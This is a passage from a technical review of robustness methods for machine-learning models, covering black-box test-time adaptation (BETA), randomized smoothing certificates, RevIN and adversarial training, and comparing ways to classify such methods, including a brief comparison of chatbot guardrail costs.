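*H* is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and *μ* is the size of the shift. If the entropy is 1.20 after the first shift and 1.10 after the second, the prompt should move in the second direction. The two queries give the slope along only one random direction in a 39,936-dimensional space, so the estimate is very noisy.

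Minimising entropy without labels is also risky, because a prompt can lower entropy by spoiling the image in a way that makes the classifier confident and wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried three zeroth-order methods on low-contrast images, and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 26.8%, 12.7% and 4.1%. They blame the missing labels more than the search algorithm, since one of the three methods had worked in earlier research that used labelled examples.

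### How BETA gets a gradient

BETA runs a second, smaller classifier, which Zhang and colleagues call the steering model, on the customer's own computer. In their main tests, they pair a steering model of 22 million parameters (ViT-S/16) with a target of 87 million (ViT-B/16) and treat the target as if it were available only through a service.

A gradient computed on the steering model is a poor substitute for the target's own gradient. Zhang and colleagues temporarily looked inside the target to compare the two and found a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

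BETA instead takes four steps for each batch of images:

1. It adds the current prompt to the images and sends them to the service, which returns probabilities *p_B*.
2. It gives the same images to the steering model, which returns *p_S*.
3. It fuses the two predictions with a weight *α*, set to 0.4.
4. It computes the gradient of the fused prediction's entropy through the steering model only, and uses it to update the prompt.

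The fused prediction and its entropy are:

$$p_H = \alpha p_S + (1-\alpha)p_B$$

$$H(p_H) = \alpha H(p_S) + (1-\alpha)H(p_B) + JS_\alpha(p_S \,\|\, p_B)$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictions differ and is zero only if they are identical. Lowering the fused entropy therefore favors agreement as well as confidence.

Suppose the steering model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The fused prediction is 0.48 and 0.52, with an entropy of 0.69, of which disagreement contributes 0.26. If the steering model switched to 0.1 and 0.9, it would be equally confident, but the fused entropy would fall to 0.44 and the disagreement term to 0.01. The gradient therefore pushes the prompt towards the second class, which the target prefers, whereas minimising the steering model's entropy alone would have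 pushed it towards the first.

BETA drops the middle term, *H(p_B)*, when it computes the gradient. The target's answer depends on the prompt, but the customer cannot calculate how, so BETA treats *p_B* as fixed during each update.

On its own, this procedure was unstable and lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 51.6%. BETA adds two safeguards. It ignores images on which the steering model is very uncertain, and it penalises prompts that change the steering model's predictions too much. Each safeguard alone raised accuracy to about 60%, and both together raised it to 62.6%. BETA also updates the steering model's normalization parameters as it goes, much as Tent does.

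### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

These figures come from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs from 1,000 categories with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Zhang and colleagues used the highest severity and the ViT-B/16 target:

| Method | Class, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | Accuracy | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 55.5% | 1 |
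| LAME | Black-box | 54.1% | 1 |
| Average over altered copies | Black-box | 55.6% | 64 |
| Best zeroth-order prompt | Black-box | 56.0% | 16 |
| DDA, which cleans images first | Black-box | 56.9% | 2 |
| T3A | Grey-box | 56.9% | – |
| Tent | White-box | 59.6% | – |
| BETA | Black-box | 62.6% | 1 |
| ETA | White-box | 65.8% | – |

ETA works like Tent but learns only from images that are reliable and sufficiently different from earlier ones. Its lead of 3.2 points over BETA is one estimate of what a customer loses without access to the model's internals. With a larger target, ViT-L/16, the lead was 2.1 points.

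BETA's average lead over Tent comes from foggy images, where Tent collapsed to 2.2% and BETA scored 66.1%. Without fog, the published scores average 63.7% for Tent and 62.3% for BETA, and Tent is ahead on eight of the 15 corruptions. The collapse is a serious fault in a method that runs unsupervised, but the comparison shows that BETA is more stable than Tent on this test, not that it is generally more accurate.

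LAME's result is what we would expect from Boudiaf and colleagues' own findings, because this test uses shuffled images. The result gives little evidence of how LAME would perform on video.

### What the queries cost

Zhang and colleagues also tested BETA on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service that charged $0.0032 per request. At that price, classifying 50,000 images costs $160 with one query per image, $2,560 with 16 and $10,240 with 64.

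On low-contrast images, BETA improved accuracy by 5.2 points for $0.40, while a zeroth-order method cost over $100 for a similar gain. The paper's claim that BETA is 250 times cheaper is based on this comparison. The zeroth-order methods use 16 queries per image, which explains only part of that ratio. They also need about 16 times as many images to learn an equally good prompt, which explains the rest.

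The $0.40 result also comes from a small sample of about 125 images, 5.2% of which is six or seven. A larger test on the same service is more convincing. Across 15 corruptions, with $5 buying about 1,560 images for each, BETA raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 54.7%, while LAME lowered it to 43.2%.

Extra queries also slow prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary prediction took 45 milliseconds, BETA took 48, a zeroth-order method took 450, and averaging over 64 altered copies took 1,800.

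### Requirements that "black-box" leaves out

A black-box method needs little access to the target model, but it may need other resources. DDA queries the classifier only twice per image, but first it cleans the image with a diffusion model, which removes the corruption in many small steps. Someone has to train the diffusion model on the same kind of data as the classifier, and running it took 12.7 seconds per image and 23 gigabytes of graphics memory. Zhang and colleagues could test DDA because a trained diffusion model was publicly available, but there might not be one for a private commercial classifier.

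BETA needs 2.6 gigabytes of graphics memory and a steering model that recognises the same categories as the target. Such models are easy to find for ImageNet. For other tasks, Zhang and colleagues build one from CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, using only the category names. This raised accuracy on satellite images from 42.0% to 53.3%. They expect this approach to fail where CLIP represents the category names poorly, as with specialised pathology codes.

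The steering model is itself a classifier, so some of BETA's gain might simply be the benefit of a second opinion. Several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments bear on this, all with the ViT-B/16 target:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering model alone, no adaptation | 39.5% |
| Steering model alone, adapted with Tent | 51.9% |
| Target alone, no adaptation | 55.5% |
| Adapted steering model and target, averaged | 57.1% |
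| Steering model alone, adapted with SAR | 57.4% |
| BETA | 62.6% |

Adapting the steering model and averaging its predictions with the target's accounts for 1.6 points of BETA's 7.1-point gain. This suggests that most of the gain comes from learning the prompt using both models' predictions. A better steering model also helps. Accuracy was 58.2% with a 6-million-parameter steering model and 62.6% with the usual 22-million-parameter one.

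One weakness in this evidence is that SAR, a more stable relative of Tent, brings the steering model to 57.4% by itself. Zhang and colleagues describe this as well below the target model's starting accuracy, which is true for ViT-L/16 (61.1%) but not for ViT-B/16. The average in the table used a simpler form of adaptation, so averaging the target with the SAR-adapted model would be a harder test for BETA. BETA's published algorithm also allows the final answer to be either the target's prediction or a fused one. The fused answer directly includes the steering model's prediction, so only the target's own accuracy on prompted images would show how much the prompt had helped it.

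The ViT-L/16 results are better evidence that BETA can improve a model stronger than the local model that steers it. BETA raised ViT-L/16 from 61.1% to 65.1%, although none of the adaptation methods tested on the local model brought it above 57.4%. A customer renting a model closer to ViT-B/16 would be sensible to try the adapted local model first, since it beat the unadapted ViT-B/16 without any paid queries.

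## Target: inputs, the model itself or outputs

Windmann and colleagues classify robustness methods by whether they act on the input, the model or the output. The input level includes altered training examples as well as live readings. The model level, where most training methods act, includes the training objective as well as the architecture. The output level includes ranges of predictions and the decisions that follow. A customer who rents a forecaster can work at the input level by repairing readings before sending them, or at the output level by adjusting the forecast that comes back.

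Of the seven methods in their benchmark, two are input level, three are model level and two are output level.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts robustness practices into similar groups, but by project phase. Developers clean and augment data first, then change the training or architecture, and after deployment they estimate confidence and reject doubtful predictions. Some methods don't fit a single phase. For example, a turbine operator who fills gaps in live readings is cleaning data after deployment.

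### A clear case at each level

Imputation is clearly an input-level method when it fills in missing readings before they reach a fixed forecaster. Suppose one of the turbine's two wind sensors fails, and in past data it read 0.4 metres per second higher than the other on average. If the working sensor reads 8.0, imputation fills in 8.4 for the failed one. Engineers call a model that estimates one sensor's readings from others a soft sensor. The forecaster needs no change, but nothing in its input marks the value as an estimate, so it gives a bad estimate as much weight as a good measurement.

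Developers can also handle missing readings in the model itself. Windmann and colleagues list several forecasters whose architecture accepts incomplete histories, so nobody has to fill the gaps first.

Adaptive robust loss, which Jonathan Barron proposed in 2019, is a clear model-level method. It changes how heavily training penalises large errors. Compare half the squared error with one of the alternatives that Barron's loss includes, where *e* is the error of a forecast:

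$$\frac{e^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{e^2+1}-1$$

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each error affects the weight updates. With squared error, an error of 10 has ten times the effect of an error of 1. With the pseudo-Huber loss, √(x² + 1) − 1 for an error x, it has only 1.4 times the effect. Barron's loss includes both of these formulas and others, up to scaling, and selects among them with a shape parameter that training can adjust along with the weights.

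Adaptive robust loss limits the influence of outliers in the training data, which is different from training the forecaster to handle faulty readings in use. On the turbine task, it raised average error both with and without faults.

Conformal prediction intervals are a clear output-level method. The operator takes 99 past forecasts on data not used in training, sorts their errors by size and finds the 90th smallest, which might be 0.4 megawatts. A new forecast of 1.3 megawatts then becomes a range from 0.9 to 1.7. The range contains the actual power at least 90% of the time, provided that the new case is statistically interchangeable with the old ones. A sensor fault breaks that condition. Adaptive versions widen the range after misses and narrow it after successes.

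The system can also use the range to abstain, withholding any forecast whose range is too wide to be useful. The range alone does not change the forecast, so it cannot improve the mean squared error, even if it helps the operator.

### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing is harder to place because it disturbs the inputs and combines the outputs. It turns an ordinary classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier *g*, which returns the class that *f* chooses most often on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it as:

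$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

To classify a photograph, *g* makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, runs *f* on each copy and returns the most common prediction.

The method's attraction is that it comes with a guarantee, called a certificate. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the photograph smaller than a radius *R* can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

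$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here *p_A* is the probability that *f* assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and *p_B* is the probability for the runner-up. *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

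With noise of 0.25, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up probability of 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. Within this radius, an attacker could change one pixel by about 81 of its 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 levels each.

The proof relies on the fact that an attacker who alters the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change *δ*. The top class then keeps a probability of:

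$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.2 can lower the top class's share of the votes from 90% to 68%, which is still enough to win. A change of size 0.32 can lower it to 50%.

More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. If *σ* doubled to 0.5 and the probabilities stayed the same, the radius would double to 0.64. But if the extra noise moved the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.26. Noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers scored 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

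For a neural network, no one can calculate *p_A* and *p_B* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. A prediction from 100 noisy copies of a photograph took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained when the vote was too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Certifying a radius with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per photograph.

### Why the base model has to tolerate noise

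The certificate requires no assumptions about the base model. Accordingly, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes the main advantage of smoothed regression models as protection without retraining.

A valid certificate can still be of little use. Suppose the classifier was trained only on clean photographs and gives the top class a probability of 0.55 on noisy copies, against 0.45 for the runner-up. The radius falls from 0.32 to 0.03, and the winning class is more likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues explain that photographs with moderately strong noise look almost nothing like those in an ordinary training set, so they trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of noise they used for smoothing. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) also treats this training as necessary for large certified radii.

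*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares base classifiers with and without noise training on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee at a given radius, was much lower without noise training. The paper concludes that smoothing's dependence on this training weakens its appeal "as a truly post-hoc defense".

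Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by placing a separate denoising model in front of it. The system adds noise to each copy of the input, removes as much of the noise as it can, classifies the result and takes the vote. Because the theorem holds for any base classifier, it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) presents denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training the classifier from scratch, although someone still has to train the denoiser. The denoiser removes noise that the method itself added, whereas input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes.

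Lin and colleagues instead run the classifier once, use its internal gradients to approximate how noise would affect the class scores, and draw samples from that approximation. Their method needs no training on noisy inputs, and they report that it ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices. But it requires access to the classifier's internals, so a customer who can only send queries cannot use it. The statistical bound also covers only sampling error, so the guarantee depends on how well the approximation matches the classifier's real behaviour on noisy inputs.

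Whether smoothing is post-hoc depends on the base model. If developers must first train the base model with noise, the full method is ante-hoc, as test-time training is because of the preparation it needs. With a denoiser, smoothing is post-hoc relative to the classifier. Windmann and colleagues wrapped fixed forecasters, so "post-hoc" is correct for the version they tested. That version had almost no effect on degradation in the turbine task.

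### Smoothing a forecast

Forecasts have no classes to vote on, so smoothing can average the forecasts for the noisy copies instead. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) extends smoothing to regression in this way. Its certificate for averages requires the model's outputs to stay within fixed bounds, because a single extreme output could otherwise move the average by any amount.

Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, replace the average with a trimmed mean. They sort the *n* forecasts from lowest to highest, *F₁* to *F_n*, and discard the *m* lowest and the *m* highest, where *m* is a fraction *α* of *n*, rounded to a whole number:

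$$g_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{k=m+1}^{n-m}F_k$$

Suppose ten noisy copies of the turbine's history give forecasts of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5 and 9.0 megawatts. Their ordinary mean is 2.07. Trimming 20% from each end removes the two lowest and two highest forecasts and gives a mean of 1.32. With no trimming, the trimmed mean equals the ordinary mean. As *α*, the fraction trimmed from each end, approaches one half, it becomes the median.

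The certificate requires the user to say how far a forecast may move and still be acceptable. If no more than *m* of the noisy forecasts are unacceptable, trimming removes all the bad ones even when they lie on the same side, so the trimmed mean must be acceptable. With 50 copies, each of which has a 90% chance of giving an acceptable forecast, the guaranteed probabilities are:

| Trimmed from each end | Bad forecasts the method can remove | Guaranteed chance of an acceptable result |
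|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 62% |
| 15% | 8 | 94% |
| 20% | 10 | 99% |

A single noisy forecast would be acceptable 90% of the time, so light trimming gives a weaker guarantee than no aggregation. Rekavandi and colleagues find that the trimmed fraction must be somewhat larger than the expected share of bad forecasts.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that the implementation measures how far the forecast moves from the base model's forecast on the undisturbed input. Such a certificate limits that movement but does not limit the error in the original forecast.

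Smoothing also has no effect on some models. In a linear forecaster, positive and negative noise cancel out on average. Cohen and colleagues prove the equivalent result for two-class linear classifiers. Windmann and colleagues smoothed DLinear, a linear forecaster, on road-traffic data and measured no change, to three decimal places.

There is less evidence for trimmed smoothing on large inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on an idealised model of neural-network training. Trimmed smoothing kept adversarial error stable on synthetic data with one input but performed poorly on high-dimensional synthetic data and on real data. The turbine forecaster's input is also high-dimensional, with 65 channels and 96 hours of history, or 6,240 inputs. Because the experiment tested adversarial changes, it provides little evidence about ordinary sensor faults.

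Windmann and colleagues classify smoothing as an output-level method because it works on the predictions of a fixed model. This is reasonable, since most input-level methods are meant to bring the readings closer to their true values, whereas smoothing moves them further away and relies on aggregating the predictions to compensate.

However, the noise provides some protection even without aggregation. Rekavandi and colleagues give a certificate for a single noisy forecast. If the forecast has a 90% chance of being acceptable with noise of 0.25, that chance stays at 80% or more for any change to the input smaller than 0.11. Without the noise, aggregation would achieve nothing, because every copy would give the same forecast. The label "output level" therefore describes the aggregation but leaves out the noise.

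### Reversible instance normalization

Reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, also acts at both ends of a forecaster, but Windmann and colleagues put it at the model level. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, designed it for series whose mean and spread change over time. For each channel, the steps before and after the forecaster's main computation are:

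$$\hat{x}_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{s}+\beta \qquad\qquad \hat{y}=s\,\frac{\tilde{y}-\beta}{\gamma}+\mu$$

Here *μ* and *s* are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current history. The forecaster learns *γ* and *β* during training. Its forecast on the normalized scale is *ỹ*, and the final forecast is *ŷ*.

Suppose the turbine's power averaged 1.5 megawatts over the last 96 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, let *γ* be 1 and *β* be 0. A reading of 2.0 then enters the main computation as 1.0. If the forecaster returns 0.6 on the normalized scale, the final forecast is 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.8 megawatts.

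Suppose the power meter reads 0.3 too high for the whole period. The mean rises to 1.8 and the normalized history stays the same, so the final forecast rises by 0.3, to 2.1. Normalization would remove a constant error in a wind sensor, leaving the forecast unchanged. But it also removes the real difference between a steadily windy period and a steadily calm one, which the forecaster may need.

RevIN has an input-level step and an output-level step, but developers train the forecaster with both in place, and its other weights come to depend on them. An operator can't simply add these steps to a finished forecaster. If the forecaster was trained on histories in which windy and calm weeks had different levels, it wasn't trained on histories that all have a mean of zero. A denoiser can be added to a finished classifier because its output resembles the clean photographs used to train the classifier.

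### Data augmentation and adversarial training

Fault augmentation and adversarial training both train the forecaster on altered histories while keeping the correct answers the same. Both change the forecaster's weights without adding components. Yet Windmann and colleagues classify fault augmentation as input level, because it changes the distribution of the training inputs, and adversarial training as model level, because it changes the training objective.

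The objectives show how close the two methods are. Adversarial training minimises the error under the worst permitted change. Augmentation instead minimises the average error over random faults *T*:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}_{T}\;\ell(f_\theta(T(X)),Y)\right]$$

Augmentation and adversarial training both change what training minimises, so the objective alone does not separate them. A better reason to classify them differently is that augmentation's random faults do not depend on the forecaster's weights *θ*. A developer could generate the faulty histories once, save them and let another team use them to train any forecaster. Adversarial changes depend on the current weights, so the training loop has to include the search for them.

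By this reasoning, training on saved adversarial examples from another model would be an input-level method, although Windmann and colleagues discuss it alongside adversarial training. Training with noise for randomized smoothing would also be input-level, so smoothing a noise-trained base model combines an input-level training method with an output-level wrapper.

### Where a method acts and what it leaves behind

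The hard cases arise because "target" can mean either the part of the process that the method's developer alters or the part of the deployed system that differs from the paired baseline. Windmann and colleagues' definitions use both meanings. Their input level includes training examples, which are gone by the time the forecaster is in use, while their output level refers to what happens "around the deployed model".

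The two meanings give the following classifications:

| Method | Windmann and colleagues' level | Where it intervenes | What differs at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation before a fixed forecaster | Input | Input | Input: a repair step |
| Adaptive robust loss | Model | Model: the objective | Model: the weights |
| Conformal intervals | Output | Output | Output: a range around the forecast |
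| Randomized smoothing of a fixed model | Output | Input and output | Input and output: added noise and aggregation |
| RevIN | Model | Model: its first and last steps | Model: two extra steps and the weights |
| Fault augmentation | Input | Input: the training data | Model: the weights |
| Adversarial training | Model | Model: the objective, through altered inputs | Model: the weights |

If we classify methods by what differs at deployment, fault augmentation is the only one in the table that changes level. It moves from the input level to the model level, alongside adversarial training, which leaves only methods that handle live readings at the input level. Imputation would also move if developers filled gaps only in the training data, because the deployed system would have different weights but no repair step.

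TAFAS raises a similar problem because it puts calibration modules around an unchanged forecaster. Windmann and colleagues describe it as a post-hoc model-level method because it adapts the forecaster's behaviour during use. That label fits if the modules count as part of the model, but if the model is only the original forecaster, TAFAS is a wrapper.

Knowing where a method intervenes is more useful to a developer planning the work, because augmentation needs changes to the data pipeline and adversarial training needs changes to the training loop. Differences at deployment matter more to the operator, because a repair model can fail and needs monitoring, and smoothing requires many forecasts instead of one.

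## How the three distinctions combine, and other ways to classify the same methods

Two stages, three access classes and three targets give 18 combinations. The seven methods that Windmann and colleagues test fall into four of them. Some of the other 14 contain well-known methods that their benchmark leaves out, and some are impossible.

### Combinations that cannot occur

By Windmann and colleagues' definition, a black-box method needs a trained predictor to query, so it cannot be ante-hoc, whatever its target. This rules out three combinations. The definition also forbids changing the predictor, which is what a model-level method does, so a post-hoc black-box method cannot be model level either. That leaves 14 combinations. (If deployment were the boundary, a wrapper built after training but before deployment would be ante-hoc, and only the two black-box, model-level combinations would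 be impossible.)

It is doubtful whether any methods are both ante-hoc and output-level. Windmann and colleagues list none in their survey of methods outside the benchmark, and their definition of the output level suggests that the model already exists. One candidate, from a review of 380 papers by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), *A.I. Robustness*, is to train a classifier to output codes that differ in more digits. A classifier with four classes usually learns to output 1000, 0100, 0010 or 0001. Any two of these codes differ in two digits, so a single wrong digit leaves a tie between classes. Developers can instead use 000000, 111100, 110011 and 001111, which differ from each other in four digits, so the correct class is still the closest after one wrong digit.

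The network has to learn these codes during training, so the method is ante-hoc. It changes the form of the output, but it also changes the last layer and what the network is trained to produce, so we could just as well call it model level. If we always did so, 12 combinations would remain.

### Seven methods in four combinations

The benchmark's seven methods are classified below. The only one not yet described is randomized training, which adds random perturbations to the histories the forecaster learns from.

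| Stage and access | Input level | Model level | Output level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc, black-box | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ante-hoc, grey-box | Randomized training, fault augmentation | RevIN, adaptive robust loss | – |
| Ante-hoc, white-box | – | Adversarial training | – |
| Post-hoc, black-box | – | Impossible | Ensembles, randomized smoothing |
| Post-hoc, grey-box | – | – | – |
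| Post-hoc, white-box | – | – | – |

Methods from outside the benchmark would fill several of the gaps. Tent is post-hoc, white-box and model level. LAME, which uses the classifier's features, is post-hoc, white-box and output level. A wrapper that lets a trained forecaster run on only some of its variables is post-hoc, black-box and input level.

Both post-hoc methods in the benchmark are also black-box and output level, and none of the five ante-hoc methods is either. Any comparison between the two groups therefore changes all three labels at once. To see what this means for the results, suppose that a method's effect on degradation is a sum of separate contributions:

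$$\text{effect}=\mu+sP+bB+oO+wW+mM$$

Here *P* is 1 for a post-hoc method and 0 otherwise. *B*, *O*, *W* and *M* are defined the same way for black-box, output-level, white-box and model-level methods, and *μ* is the effect of an ante-hoc, grey-box, input-level method. *P*, *B* and *O* are equal for each of the seven methods, so we can estimate *s* + *b* + *o* from the results, but not the three separately. If the post-hoc methods reduced degradation by 0.02 more than the others, the cause could be their stage, their access or their target, and testing twenty more ensembles would not show which.

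The ante-hoc methods are more informative because they include two grey-box groups that differ only in target and two model-level groups that differ only in access. But adversarial training is the only white-box method, so anything peculiar to it would look like an effect of white-box access.

Windmann and colleagues compare each method with its paired baseline, so this problem doesn't undermine the measured effect of an individual method. It matters only when a reader wants to explain why one group of methods did better than another.

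### Pairs that would isolate one distinction

A better test would compare two methods that differ in one label and are otherwise as similar as possible. For the turbine forecaster, suitable pairs might be:

| Distinction tested | First method | Second method | Labels they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Adversarial training from the start | Adversarial fine-tuning of a finished forecaster | White-box, model level |
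| Access | Adversarial training that searches with gradients | Adversarial training that tries random changes and keeps the worst | Ante-hoc, model level |
| Target | A running median of the sensor readings | A running median of the forecasts | Post-hoc, black-box |

In the stage pair, each forecaster should receive as many ordinary updates and as many adversarial updates as the other. Otherwise the evaluator would measure the amount of adversarial training as well as its timing.

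The access pair would measure how much gradients help, which could be a lot. Suppose that each of the 6,240 readings in the turbine's history affects the error equally strongly and can move up or down by a small fixed amount. Following the gradient then raises the error about √6,240, or 79, times as much as a typical random choice of directions. The best of 20 random choices would raise it only about 2% as much as following the gradient.

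The running medians show why the target can matter. If three successive wind readings are 8.1, 15.6 and 8.3 metres per second, an input filter replaces them with their median, 8.3, and the false spike disappears. An output filter instead takes the median of the last three forecasts made for the same hour. The forecaster uses the past 96 hours of readings, so the spike stays in its input for 96 hourly forecasts, and all three forecasts may be wrong in the same way. The output filter would help mainly if the forecasts depended most on the latest reading. SensorFault-Bench draws its test histories independently, so it would need runs of consecutive histories to include the output filter.

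A black-box method cannot be ante-hoc, so it can never be in a pair of methods that differ only in stage. To explain the difference between an ensemble and fault augmentation, an evaluator would need two intermediate methods. The evaluator could compare the ensemble to a model that repairs live readings, then compare the repair model to fine-tuning on faulty histories, and finally compare fine-tuning to fault augmentation from the start of training. Each step changes one label, although the middle step also replaces one technique with a very different one.

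A real target pair comes from work on guardrails, which are filters placed around a chatbot to block harmful exchanges. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran three detectors in two positions, once on the user's prompt and once on the chatbot's response. Both positions are post-hoc and black-box. They scaled each cost so that the best of 13 guardrail configurations scored 1 and the worst scored 0. On harmless prompts that look suspicious, the results were:

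| Detector | Delay, checking prompts | Delay, checking responses | False alarms, checking prompts | False alarms, checking responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

All three detectors caused more delay when they checked responses than when they checked prompts, because they had to wait for the chatbot to finish writing. A detector that blocks a prompt can save time, since the chatbot then writes nothing. But all three raised fewer false alarms on responses, presumably because a harmless answer is easier to recognise than a harmless intention. Memory use was almost the same in both positions. These differences are easier to interpret than those between an ensemble and adversarial training, because the detector stays the same.

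### Other ways to sort the same methods

Wang, Ji and colleagues describe this as a difference of stage, not target. They use "stage" to mean when a guardrail acts on one exchange: before the prompt reaches the chatbot, while the chatbot computes its answer, or after the answer is complete. Windmann and colleagues use "stage" to refer to the model's history, so almost every guardrail is post-hoc in their scheme because it is placed around a finished chatbot. The two schemes classify methods by different properties, as do several others.

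Tocchetti and colleagues sort methods by phase of development. Developers can process the training data, build robustness into the model through its training or architecture, or improve the model after training. They call this last phase "post-processing", but it covers more than changes to outputs. It includes pruning, which removes parts of a finished network, and a word-recognition model that corrects spelling mistakes before the text reaches a classifier. It also includes the output codes described above, although a network has to be trained to produce them. They use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" only for what an attacker knows, so their classes do not show whether a customer could apply a method to a rented model.

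Research on algorithmic fairness, which tries to stop models from disadvantaging particular groups of people, also divides its methods into three classes. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), distinguishes them by when they intervene. A lender could give some past applicants more weight in the training data (pre-processing), add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective (in-processing), or adjust the approval threshold of a finished model (post-processing). Ferrara describes a typical trade-off for each class. Pre-processing works with many models but can destroy useful patterns in the data. In-processing usually gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness but is tied to particular architectures. Post-processing avoids retraining but can make the predictions worse.

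The table below applies each scheme's definitions to five robustness methods.

| Method | Three-part scheme | Development phase | Fairness classes | Guardrail stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on faulty histories | Ante-hoc, grey-box, input | Training data | Pre-processing | Not a guardrail |
| Adversarial training | Ante-hoc, white-box, model | In-model | In-processing | Not a guardrail |
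| Pruning a finished model | Post-hoc, white-box, model | Post-processing | No clear class | Not a guardrail |
| Repairing live inputs | Post-hoc, black-box, input | Post-processing | No clear class | Pre-processing |
| Aggregating predictions on altered copies | Post-hoc, black-box, output | Post-processing | Post-processing | Post-processing |

Tocchetti and colleagues classify repairing live inputs as post-processing because it happens after training, but it counts as pre-processing in the guardrail scheme because it happens before each prediction. Anyone who combines results from these literatures has to check whether "pre" and "post" are relative to training or to prediction.

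For the seven methods in SensorFault-Bench, the older fairness classes work nearly as well as the three-part scheme. Randomized training and fault augmentation would be pre-processing. RevIN, adaptive robust loss and adversarial training would be in-processing, and ensembles and smoothing would be post-processing. The three-part scheme adds only the distinction between adversarial training and the other two in-processing methods. It is more useful for methods such as live repair and Tent, which act on a finished model but not on its outputs.

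Classifying methods in only one way also encourages generalisations that may not hold. For example, in-processing methods are not always tied to one architecture. Windmann and colleagues applied adaptive robust loss to all five architectures they trained. Labelling stage and access separately makes such exceptions easier to see.

The guardrail scheme has six dimensions, including stage, whether the method works on a black-box model, and whether it alters the input. Wang, Ji and colleagues call methods that alter the input "dynamic". This last dimension helps classify methods that act on both inputs and outputs. For example, SmoothLLM, a relative of randomized smoothing, sends a chatbot several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Wang, Ji and colleagues class it as post-processing, which covers the vote, and as dynamic, which covers the altered prompts.

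Adding a dimension does not always add information, however. Guardrails that act while the chatbot computes its answer typically need white-box access because they read gradients or internal states. For these guardrails, the stage label usually implies the access label, much as "black-box" implies "post-hoc" in the three-part scheme.

### Does the three-part scheme work?

A good classification should place every method in the field in exactly one class. Two readers should assign a method to the same class, and they should learn something new about the method from its class.

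The classes can overlap. The grey-box definition includes "model-composition hooks", which could well describe an ensemble, since an ensemble is composed of several models. Windmann and colleagues' black-box label for ensembles is sensible, but the definitions alone do not require it. A complete system can also belong in several classes at once, as does a commercial forecasting system Windmann and colleagues mention, which retrains periodically, accepts missing values and filters anomalies. The scheme therefore works better for individual components. Overlap also occurs in the rival schemes. Tocchetti and colleagues discuss one technique, which generates examples close to a classifier's decision boundary, under both training data and post-processing. The guardrail scheme avoids the problem by allowing several labels within a dimension, so a detector that can check both prompts and responses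 receives both labels.

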